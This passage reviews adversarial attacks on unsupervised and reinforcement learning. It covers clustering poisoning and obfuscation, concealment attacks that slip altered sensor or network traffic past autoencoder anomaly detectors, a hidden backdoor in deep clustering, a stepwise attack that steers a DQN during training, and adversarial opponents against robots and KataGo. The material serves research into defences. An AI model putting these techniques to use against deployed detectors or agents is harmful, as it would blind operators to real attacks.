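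The training did much less to stop a targeted attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska altered photographs of cats to give them the embeddings of dogs, and vice versa, to fool a classifier the attacker could not see. Training reduced the attack's success rate from 34% to 15% with three attack steps, but only from 76% to 72% with 50. They note that the perturbations for the trained encoder were easier to see and had more meaningful shapes, so some of the changed labels may not have been errors.

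Later work also distinguishes the size of a shift in an embedding from its effect. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) finds that perturbations that move an embedding nearly the same distance can have substantially different effects on the model's predictions, depending on the direction. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) finds that perturbations designed to lower CLIP's cosine similarity between an image and a text may fail when the comparison uses richer descriptions, in which case training on them gives less protection.

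Distance may be a better guide to the effects of accidental changes, because these don't come from a search for harmful directions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that ordinary disturbances moved the embeddings of widely used encoders enough to affect the programs built on them. Fine-tuning the encoders to undo these shifts made them more robust without making them less useful.

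### Clusters that move with the data

Altering a picture doesn't change the encoder that processes it. Many clustering algorithms, however, calculate the groups from the same data they sort, so altering one point can change the groups. This makes it harder to distinguish poisoning from an attack on a finished model.

The best-known clustering method, k-means, divides the data into k groups to minimize the sum of the squared distances from each point to its group's mean. Suppose k is 2 and the points are 0, m and 4. Grouping m with 0 gives a sum of m²/2, and grouping it with 4 gives (4 − m)²/2.

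| m | Sum for {0, m} and {4} | Sum for {0} and {m, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.805 | 2.205 |
| 2.1 | 2.205 | 1.805 |

The middle point is grouped with 0 when it lies at 1.9 and with 4 when it lies at 2.1. Neither grouping is wrong by any outside standard, so the change is not an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense. It shows only that a small move can change the grouping when a point lies near the middle.

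The move can also affect unaltered points. When m is 1.9, the group means are 0.95 and 4, and when it is 2.1, they are 0 and 3.05. If a program assigns new points to the nearest mean, the dividing line moves from about 2.48 to 1.53. A new point at 2 goes into the group with 0 in the first case and the group with 4 in the second.

### Comparing two groupings

Counting changed labels does not reliably measure such an effect, because cluster names are arbitrary. Swapping the names "cluster 1" and "cluster 2" changes every label in those two clusters but leaves the grouping the same. The Rand index R avoids this problem. It is the share of all pairs of points that are either together in both groupings or separate in both.

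Two unrelated groupings will agree on some pairs by chance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Hubert and Arabie introduced in 1985, corrects for this:

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the average value of R for random groupings with the same cluster sizes. Identical groupings score 1. A score of 0 means the groupings agree as much as would be expected by chance (*K-Midranks*, 2026).

If ten points form two groups of five and an attack moves one point to the other group, nine of the 45 pairs change, because the point is separated from four points and joined with five. R is then 0.8, E is about 0.504 and the ARI is about 0.60. In the three-point example, only the pair 0 and 4 keeps its status, so R is 1/3. Since E is 5/9, the ARI is −0.5. Moving one point in a small dataset can therefore produce a score below chance.

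The score also depends on the reference grouping. Comparing the result with the grouping before the attack measures only how much the attack changed the grouping. Researchers can instead use known classes that they withheld from the algorithm, as *K-Midranks* does to compare clustering methods. Those classes are an outside standard only if they are the division someone wanted. An algorithm that sorted handwritten digits by slant would score badly against the digit labels, even if slant was a sensible way to divide them.

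### Bridges, outliers and single points

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, a 2013 paper posted online in 2018, Biggio and colleagues distinguish two aims an attacker may have. A poisoning attacker adds points that spoil the grouping of other people's data. An obfuscation attacker slightly alters her own points to hide them in a different cluster, for example to place a malicious program among harmless ones.

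In their experiments, they attacked single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest together. A few added points can form a bridge between two clusters and cause the algorithm to merge them. Suppose the data are 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the algorithm stops when the smallest gap between clusters exceeds 1.5. It finds {0, 1} and {5, 6}. If an attacker adds points at 2.4 and 3.7, no gap between neighboring points is larger than 1.4, so everything merges into one cluster.

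Biggio and colleagues concluded that an attacker who controls a very small fraction of the data may be able to seriously damage single-linkage clustering. They expected methods that use averages, such as k-means, to be more robust to poisoning, though not necessarily to obfuscation. In this example, k-means with two groups resists the bridge. It puts 2.4 with 0 and 1, and 3.7 with 5 and 6, so the original points stay in their groups.

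But k-means is sensitive to outliers. If the attacker adds one point at 100 instead, k-means gives that point its own cluster and merges the other four. Single-linkage clustering would leave both original clusters intact. In *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026) reduce this sensitivity by choosing cluster centres for the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed data. Their method also gives each point a weight in every cluster instead of assigning it to just one. In the three-point example, the middle point's weights could then change gradually as m passes 2.

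A point at 100 would also be easy to notice. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra and colleagues (2019) therefore alter a single existing point without making it an outlier. The attacker doesn't need to know how the algorithm works, but a flat boundary must be able to separate the clusters. Moving the point shifts this boundary, so some unaltered points change clusters. Chhabra and colleagues call these spill-over samples, and found several in every dataset and with every algorithm they tested.

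They acknowledge that adversarial examples are hard even to define without labels, because calling the spill-over points misclustered assumes that they were in the right groups before. The attack is still evidence of instability, since one inconspicuous change affects the results for other people's data. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) no longer requires a flat boundary. It uses a genetic algorithm that keeps and varies the most effective perturbations over many generations.

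Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn pictures into embeddings that are easier to group. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) attacked such models with perturbations from a generative network, assuming an attacker who can see a model's outputs but doesn't know which model it is. They report high success rates against several models, and the attack significantly reduced the performance of Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces.

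Grouping faces has a correct answer, because each photograph shows a particular person. If a perturbation moves a photograph of one woman into a cluster of photographs of another, the result is wrong whatever the service calls its clusters. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies attackers who plant a hidden weakness in the model instead. They distort the arrangement of the embeddings so that they can manipulate the clusters while the model still groups clean data normally.

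### Anomalies with a hidden true answer

Anomaly detection also divides data into groups, but its two groups have fixed meanings, normal and anomalous. A common method trains an autoencoder only on normal data, so it should reconstruct normal inputs well and anomalous ones badly. The method then flags a new input as anomalous when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

Suppose two sensors in a water system normally give equal readings between 0 and 5, and an autoencoder replaces both readings with their average. During an attack, the sensors read 1 and 3. The autoencoder returns 2 and 2, so the mean squared error is 1, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.5. If the attacker changes the readings to 1.5 and 2.5, the output is the same, but the error falls to 0.25 and there is no alarm. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control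 Systems* (2019) studies such attacks on detectors for water distribution systems.

The water system is still under attack whatever the detector's output and however the readings are falsified, so the true answer doesn't change. As with steering angles sorted into left, straight and right, it matters only whether the reconstruction error crosses the threshold, not how far it moves. The same applies to computer networks. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes two detectors for malicious traffic that an attacker has altered to lower its anomaly score without changing what it does. They scored at least 0.99 on every reported measure in tests with several internet-connected devices. Those tests covered known attacks, but not attacks that take the new detectors into account.

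A low error can be misleading even without a perturbation. In the sensor example, readings of 100 and 100 have an error of zero, although they are far outside the normal range. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct some anomalies, even ones far from all the training data, and notes that attackers could exploit this.

Some detectors of AI-generated pictures use the rule in reverse. An autoencoder from an image generator tends to reconstruct that generator's own pictures especially well, so a low reconstruction error suggests that a picture is artificial. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the picture's maker knows which autoencoder produced it and can use that autoencoder to design the perturbation. The altered picture is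 still artificial, so classifying it as real is a mistake.

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) tests both kinds of mistake with handwritten digits. In one experiment, the digit 2 was normal and all others were anomalous. The attacker increased the reconstruction errors of the 2s and reduced those of the other digits, which made the detector's decisions wrong. Adversarial training brought the errors of the 2s back down, but they still overlapped with those of the anomalous digits. The paper's own defence, PrincipaLS, increased the errors of both groups but separated them better. The known labels show that this defence made the detector more accurate under attack, which the reconstruction errors of the normal digits alone would not have revealed.

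## Reinforcement learning: policies that play Atari games

A program that plays a video game gets a score, so researchers can measure an attack by how much it lowers the score. But most early attacks tried only to change the program's moves, which is easier to compute but doesn't always lower the score.

Two of the earliest papers are *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) and *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Both study reinforcement learning, although other writers sometimes cite them for attacks on unsupervised learning. Freiesleben cites them for "non-supervised learning settings", which is accurate because reinforcement learning is neither supervised nor unsupervised.

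### Policies, Q-values and return

At each step of a game, the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy π maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the total reward over an episode. Most training algorithms discount it by multiplying each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts as 0.37 of a point received now.

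The Q-value of an action is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. If the action always leads to the same next state s′, this is

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action from the picture on the screen, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Other training algorithms, such as A3C and TRPO, produce a network that gives each action a probability, and the agent draws its action at random.

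### Treating the preferred action as correct

The fast gradient sign method needs a correct label, and nobody has one for each frame of a game. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy plays well and treat the action it weights most heavily, a*, as the correct one. The attack then raises

J = −log π(a* | s)

This resembles substituting y ≈ f(x) in colorization, but the gradient at the original input is usually not zero, because J reaches its minimum only when a* already has probability 1.

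A DQN is the exception. It always takes its top action, which amounts to a probability of 1, and a tiny change to the screen almost never alters that. The gradient is therefore zero for nearly every input. To get around this, Huang and colleagues turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, b)

where the sum is over all actions b. Suppose that a DQN playing Pong gives Q-values of 5.00 for moving the paddle up, 4.99 for keeping it still and 1.00 for moving it down. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.498, 0.493 and 0.009. A slight change in any Q-value now changes J, so the gradient can guide the attacker. The softmax is only a tool for computing the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

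Huang and colleagues attacked policies that play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies for each game with DQN, TRPO and A3C, starting five times from different random weights, and kept up to three of the best policies for each combination of game and algorithm. The policies saw the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Each reported result is the average return over ten rollouts (complete runs of the policy).

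In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 was enough to cut the return by 50% or more. One step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on this scale, so saving the altered frame as an ordinary image would erase the perturbation. An attacker at this budget would have to change the input values inside the agent's software rather than the picture on the screen. The attacks affected policies trained with all three algorithms, but DQN policies tended to be the most vulnerable.

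They also tried ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, and the ℓ1 attack did the most damage. In one frame of Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one and the agent missed. But the comparison favours the ℓ1 attack. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the matching ℓ1 budget is ε times the number of inputs. With 28,224 inputs and an ε of 0.001, that is enough to turn about 28 inputs from black to white. It also allows every change the ℓ∞ budget allows, so the best ℓ1 attack can't be weaker than the best ℓ∞ attack.

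Perturbations made for one policy also worked on others. They were less effective against a policy trained by the same algorithm from different random weights, and less effective still against a policy trained by another algorithm. Even then, they significantly reduced the return in most games, especially at larger budgets. With an ℓ1 budget, attacks across algorithms were nearly as effective as white-box attacks in most cases. An attacker without access to the victim's network would still need access to the game to train a substitute.

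### Steering an agent while it learns

Behzadan and Munir attack an agent during training, aiming to teach it a policy that the attacker has chosen. The attacker can't change the score or the agent's network, but can slightly alter each frame before the agent sees it.

A DQN learns by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). To keep training stable, it computes the maximum with a copy of its network that it updates only at intervals. If an attacker alters the next frame, s′, so that a different action has the highest Q-value, the agent learns from that altered maximum. It also tends to take that action when it reaches the frame, particularly late in training, when it makes fewer random moves.

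The attack takes four steps:

1. Train a separate DQN on the attacker's own reward, to learn the policy that the victim should end up with.
2. Set up a replica of the victim's DQN and train it on the same frames, actions and rewards as the victim.
3. For each new frame, look up the action the attacker's policy would take, and find a perturbation that makes the replica choose it.
4. Show the altered frame to the victim and rely on transfer.

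Behzadan and Munir tested the parts separately on Pong. They took copies of a DQN at intervals during training and tried to make each one choose a random wrong action on 100 stored observations. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which changes the few inputs with the most influence on the output, always succeeded. The fast gradient sign method succeeded slightly less often as training went on. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected a second DQN trained on the same stored games.

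In the full attack, the attacker's reward was the exact opposite of the game's, so its policy was to lose. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained without interference, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

This shows that the attack ruins training, but not that the victim learned the attacker's policy, since an agent that learns nothing also loses at Pong. The attacker also kept altering frames, so some of the losses may have come from the perturbations rather than from what the agent had learned. Letting the trained victim play on unaltered frames and comparing its moves with the attacker's policy would separate these explanations. A policy with a recognisable habit, such as keeping the paddle in the top half of the screen, would be a more informative target.

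The attack also falls between adversarial examples and poisoning. Each altered frame is an adversarial example for the network at that point in training, but the lasting damage comes from training on these frames. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) classify the attack as poisoning.

### A changed action and a lost point

The Pong example with Q-values of 5.00, 4.99 and 1.00 shows the weakness of using the preferred action as the reference output. The expected loss is 0.01 if a perturbation makes the agent keep the paddle still instead of moving it up, and 4 if it makes the agent move the paddle down. Both count as a success for an attacker who only wants a different action.

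The attack of Huang and colleagues even tends to favour the harmless switch. It raises J by lowering the Q-value of "up" relative to those of the other actions, and the softmax weights each of these actions by its probability. "Still" has a probability of 0.493 and "down" only 0.009, so a small increase in the Q-value of "still" raises J about 54 times as much as the same increase for "down".

A perturbation can change the agent's choice of action without changing what happens in the game. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, point out that the Atari version of Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects on the paddle: up, down and nothing.

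Timing matters too, since a wrong move does little harm when the ball is far away. Kos and Song chose when to attack using the agent's value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from the current state. They altered a frame only when this estimate was above 1.4, which tends to happen when the agent is close to scoring. This method altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which altered about 125. They also found that applying one perturbation to ten frames in a row worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.

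Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argues that attacks should lower the expected return, because no label says whether an action is right or wrong. For a single step, this means finding the perturbation δ that minimises

Σ π(a | s + δ) · Q(s, a)

The Q-values are those of the true state, because the perturbation changes what the agent sees and not what happens in the game. An attacker may not know these Q-values, but Wang shows that the policy's own probabilities can replace them if they follow the softmax pattern. In the Pong example, the negative logarithms of the three probabilities are 0.70, 0.71 and 4.70. They differ by 0.01 and 4, exactly as the Q-values do. The attacker can therefore maximise

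−Σ π(a | s + δ) · log π(a | s)

which gives more weight to actions that the unperturbed policy considers worse. In tests on three Atari games, this attack and two older ones all disabled ordinary policies, so those results can't rank them. The difference showed up against policies that had undergone adversarial training. In Space Invaders, Wang's attack lowered their return significantly more than the others did, while in Boxing the gap was small.

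An attacker who substitutes the policy's probabilities for Q-values will misjudge any action that the agent has badly misjudged. Even with perfect Q-values, choosing the worst action at each step isn't always the worst attack. Suppose that keeping the paddle still leads to a position where a second perturbation would lose the agent another 10 points, while moving it down leads to one where no perturbation can do more harm. The attacker should then keep the paddle still, although that switch by itself lowers the expected return by only 0.01. Q-values leave out the later harm because they measure the expected return if the agent plays well from the next step on, as it would if the attack stopped.

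### Attacks on the return

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define an attacker who plans ahead. In state s, the attacker may show the agent any state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all states within an ℓ∞ budget. The game continues from the true state. Against the strongest attacker, the value of a fixed policy is

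V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where the sum is over the actions a, and E is the average over the states s′ that action a can lead to from the true state s. Since V appears on both sides, the attacker takes into account the damage that later perturbations can do.

The perturbation doesn't move the ball, so the best action stays the same. But as with the overstated house size, even an ideal policy may fail on false data, so a low return doesn't prove that the policy made an avoidable mistake.

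Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, so Zhang and colleagues also developed two approximate attacks for simulated robots that learn to walk. The maximal action difference attack searches for the observation that changes the robot's action most. The robust Sarsa attack first estimates the policy's Q-values from its behaviour, then searches for an observation that leads to an action with a low Q-value in the true state. This estimation penalises Q-values that change sharply when the action changes slightly, because they would mislead the attacker.

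The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for agents trained by PPO, a common algorithm, without any defence.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, an attack that maximized the change in the action did no more harm than random noise, while an attack of the same size guided by the Q-values cut the return by 80%. On Humanoid, the two attacks did about equal damage. The change in the action therefore predicts the loss of return better on some tasks than on others.

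Zhang and colleagues prove that if no permitted perturbation changes the action probabilities much, the return can't fall much either, but the guarantee is loose. With γ at 0.99, the limit on the loss is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward, multiplied by the largest change in the probabilities. No attack can reduce the return by more than 200 times the largest reward, because discounted returns lie between −100 and 100 times that reward. The guarantee therefore improves on this limit only if the probabilities change by less than about 1 percentage point.

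It still suggested a useful defence, which penalises changes in the agent's action during training. On Humanoid, the defence raised the average return under the strongest attack tried from 884 to 6,074, and it also raised the return without an attack. This also partly answers the worry about false observations. If a different policy can walk well under attacks of the same size, the altered observations must still contain enough information to walk, so the undefended policy's collapse was largely due to the policy itself.

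Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the agent while it learns, worked badly. When the researchers attacked half of the training steps, the Hopper agent's return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. Unlike a classifier, whose training pictures don't depend on its predictions, an agent generates its training data by acting, so one that falls over at once gets no examples of walking.

For Atari games, the defence penalises a DQN when a perturbation could change its top action. An undefended DQN that won Pong 21–0 lost 0–21 under an attack with a budget of 1/255. One defended version still won every point under attack, and its average score in Freeway fell from 33.9 to 23.7. These attacks targeted the top action, so the tests don't show how the defended DQNs would fare against an attacker who plans ahead.

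### Learning how to attack

An attacker who plans ahead has its own reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward is the victim's loss. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains a second agent whose actions are perturbations to the victim's observations. This works for a robot with a few dozen sensor readings, but it is harder in an Atari game, where the attacking agent has to choose a value for every pixel of every frame.

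Sun and colleagues split the attack into two parts. A "director" learns by trial and error which action in each state would make the victim lose the most reward in the long run. An "actor" then uses an ordinary targeted attack to find a perturbation that makes the victim take that action. The director chooses among at most 18 Atari actions, so it learns much faster than an agent that chooses thousands of pixel values. Sun and colleagues prove that if both parts solve their problems perfectly, no other attack within the same perturbation budget can be stronger.

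They attacked DQN agents in seven games with several methods at the same budget. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes. "Preferred action" is Huang and colleagues' objective, and "learned perturbation" is the 2021 method that sets every pixel.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Preferred action | Learned perturbation | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
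| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 202 | 0 |

Someone who tested the RoadRunner agent with only the preferred-action attack would have concluded that it keeps more than a third of its score under attack, when it can lose all of it. Planning ahead doesn't always help the attacker this much. In Seaquest, a preferred-action attack with a better search method reduced the score to 2,337, practically the same as the director and actor did.

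The learned perturbation had little effect on most of the games but a strong effect on walking robots. On one of them, HalfCheetah, it lowered the average return to −660, compared with −356 for the director and actor. The proof of optimality assumes perfect solutions, which trial and error doesn't always find.

Attacks on the return also demand more from the attacker. While learning, the director has to attack the victim repeatedly and observe its rewards over many games. Wang designed a one-step attack because attackers often can't practise in the victim's environment. The budgets in Sun and colleagues' tests are as low as a twentieth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, so this attacker too would need access to the agent's software.

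For a developer testing an agent, who has all of this access, the stronger attack is clearly worth using. On Ant, a four-legged robot, a policy trained with the defence of Zhang and colleagues kept an average return of 2,511 under the learned perturbation, but its return fell to −1,296 under the director and actor. A policy that Sun and colleagues trained against their own attack kept an average return of 2,986.

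### Opponents that win by lying on the ground

Outside a laboratory, an attacker can rarely edit what an agent sees. A pedestrian, for example, can't add noise to the pixels of a car's camera but can walk in front of the car. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could defeat an agent just by acting strangely in the same environment.

Gleave and colleagues used simulated contests between two robots, such as a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers kept each victim fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent for winning. The new opponent could observe the victim's behaviour but had no access to its network.

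In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. An adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%, without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

We can tell who won without a label or tolerance, but a loss doesn't prove that the runner made a mistake, because it could also lose to a good opponent. Gleave and colleagues therefore hid the opponent from the runner by fixing its observed position at a typical starting value. This "masked" runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games. A normal blocker stopped the masked runner 78% of the time, more often than it stopped the sighted runner. The adversarial blocker was therefore easy to get past, and the sighted runner lost because of how it reacted to seeing the blocker.

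The adversarial blocker had found particular positions that the runner handled badly. Strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games.

Gleave and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. These opponents meet that definition, but they aren't slightly altered inputs, because there is no original observation and no perturbation budget. The evidence of a mistake is in one respect better than in the Atari experiments, because the runner's observations are true and false data can't explain its fall.

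The attack's success varied with the victim and with the wrestlers' bodies. In sumo wrestling, falling over means losing, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than the best normal opponents did. It won much less often when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversary has less to manipulate in that case, because the victim observes only 15 numbers about its opponent's joints instead of 24. But a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

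Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10%. The retrained runner lost its skill against normal blockers unless its retraining also included them. Either way, a newly trained adversary beat it at least as often as before. The new adversaries won by tripping the runner, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, so the retraining may have removed the runner's strangest weakness.

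Gleave later worked with a team led by Tony Wang that used the same approach against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. One of their early adversaries got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while a few of the adversary's stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally treat those stones as dead and give KataGo the win. The researchers' rules, which are common in computer Go, counted them as alive and gave the adversary the win. So even though Go has an exact score, whether KataGo had blundered depended on the rules.

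Their later attack avoided this objection because it captured so many stones that the loss was disastrous under any rules. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it before KataGo responded to the danger. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a good Go player, and human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. In 2024, members of the team tested three defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with new variations on the ring.
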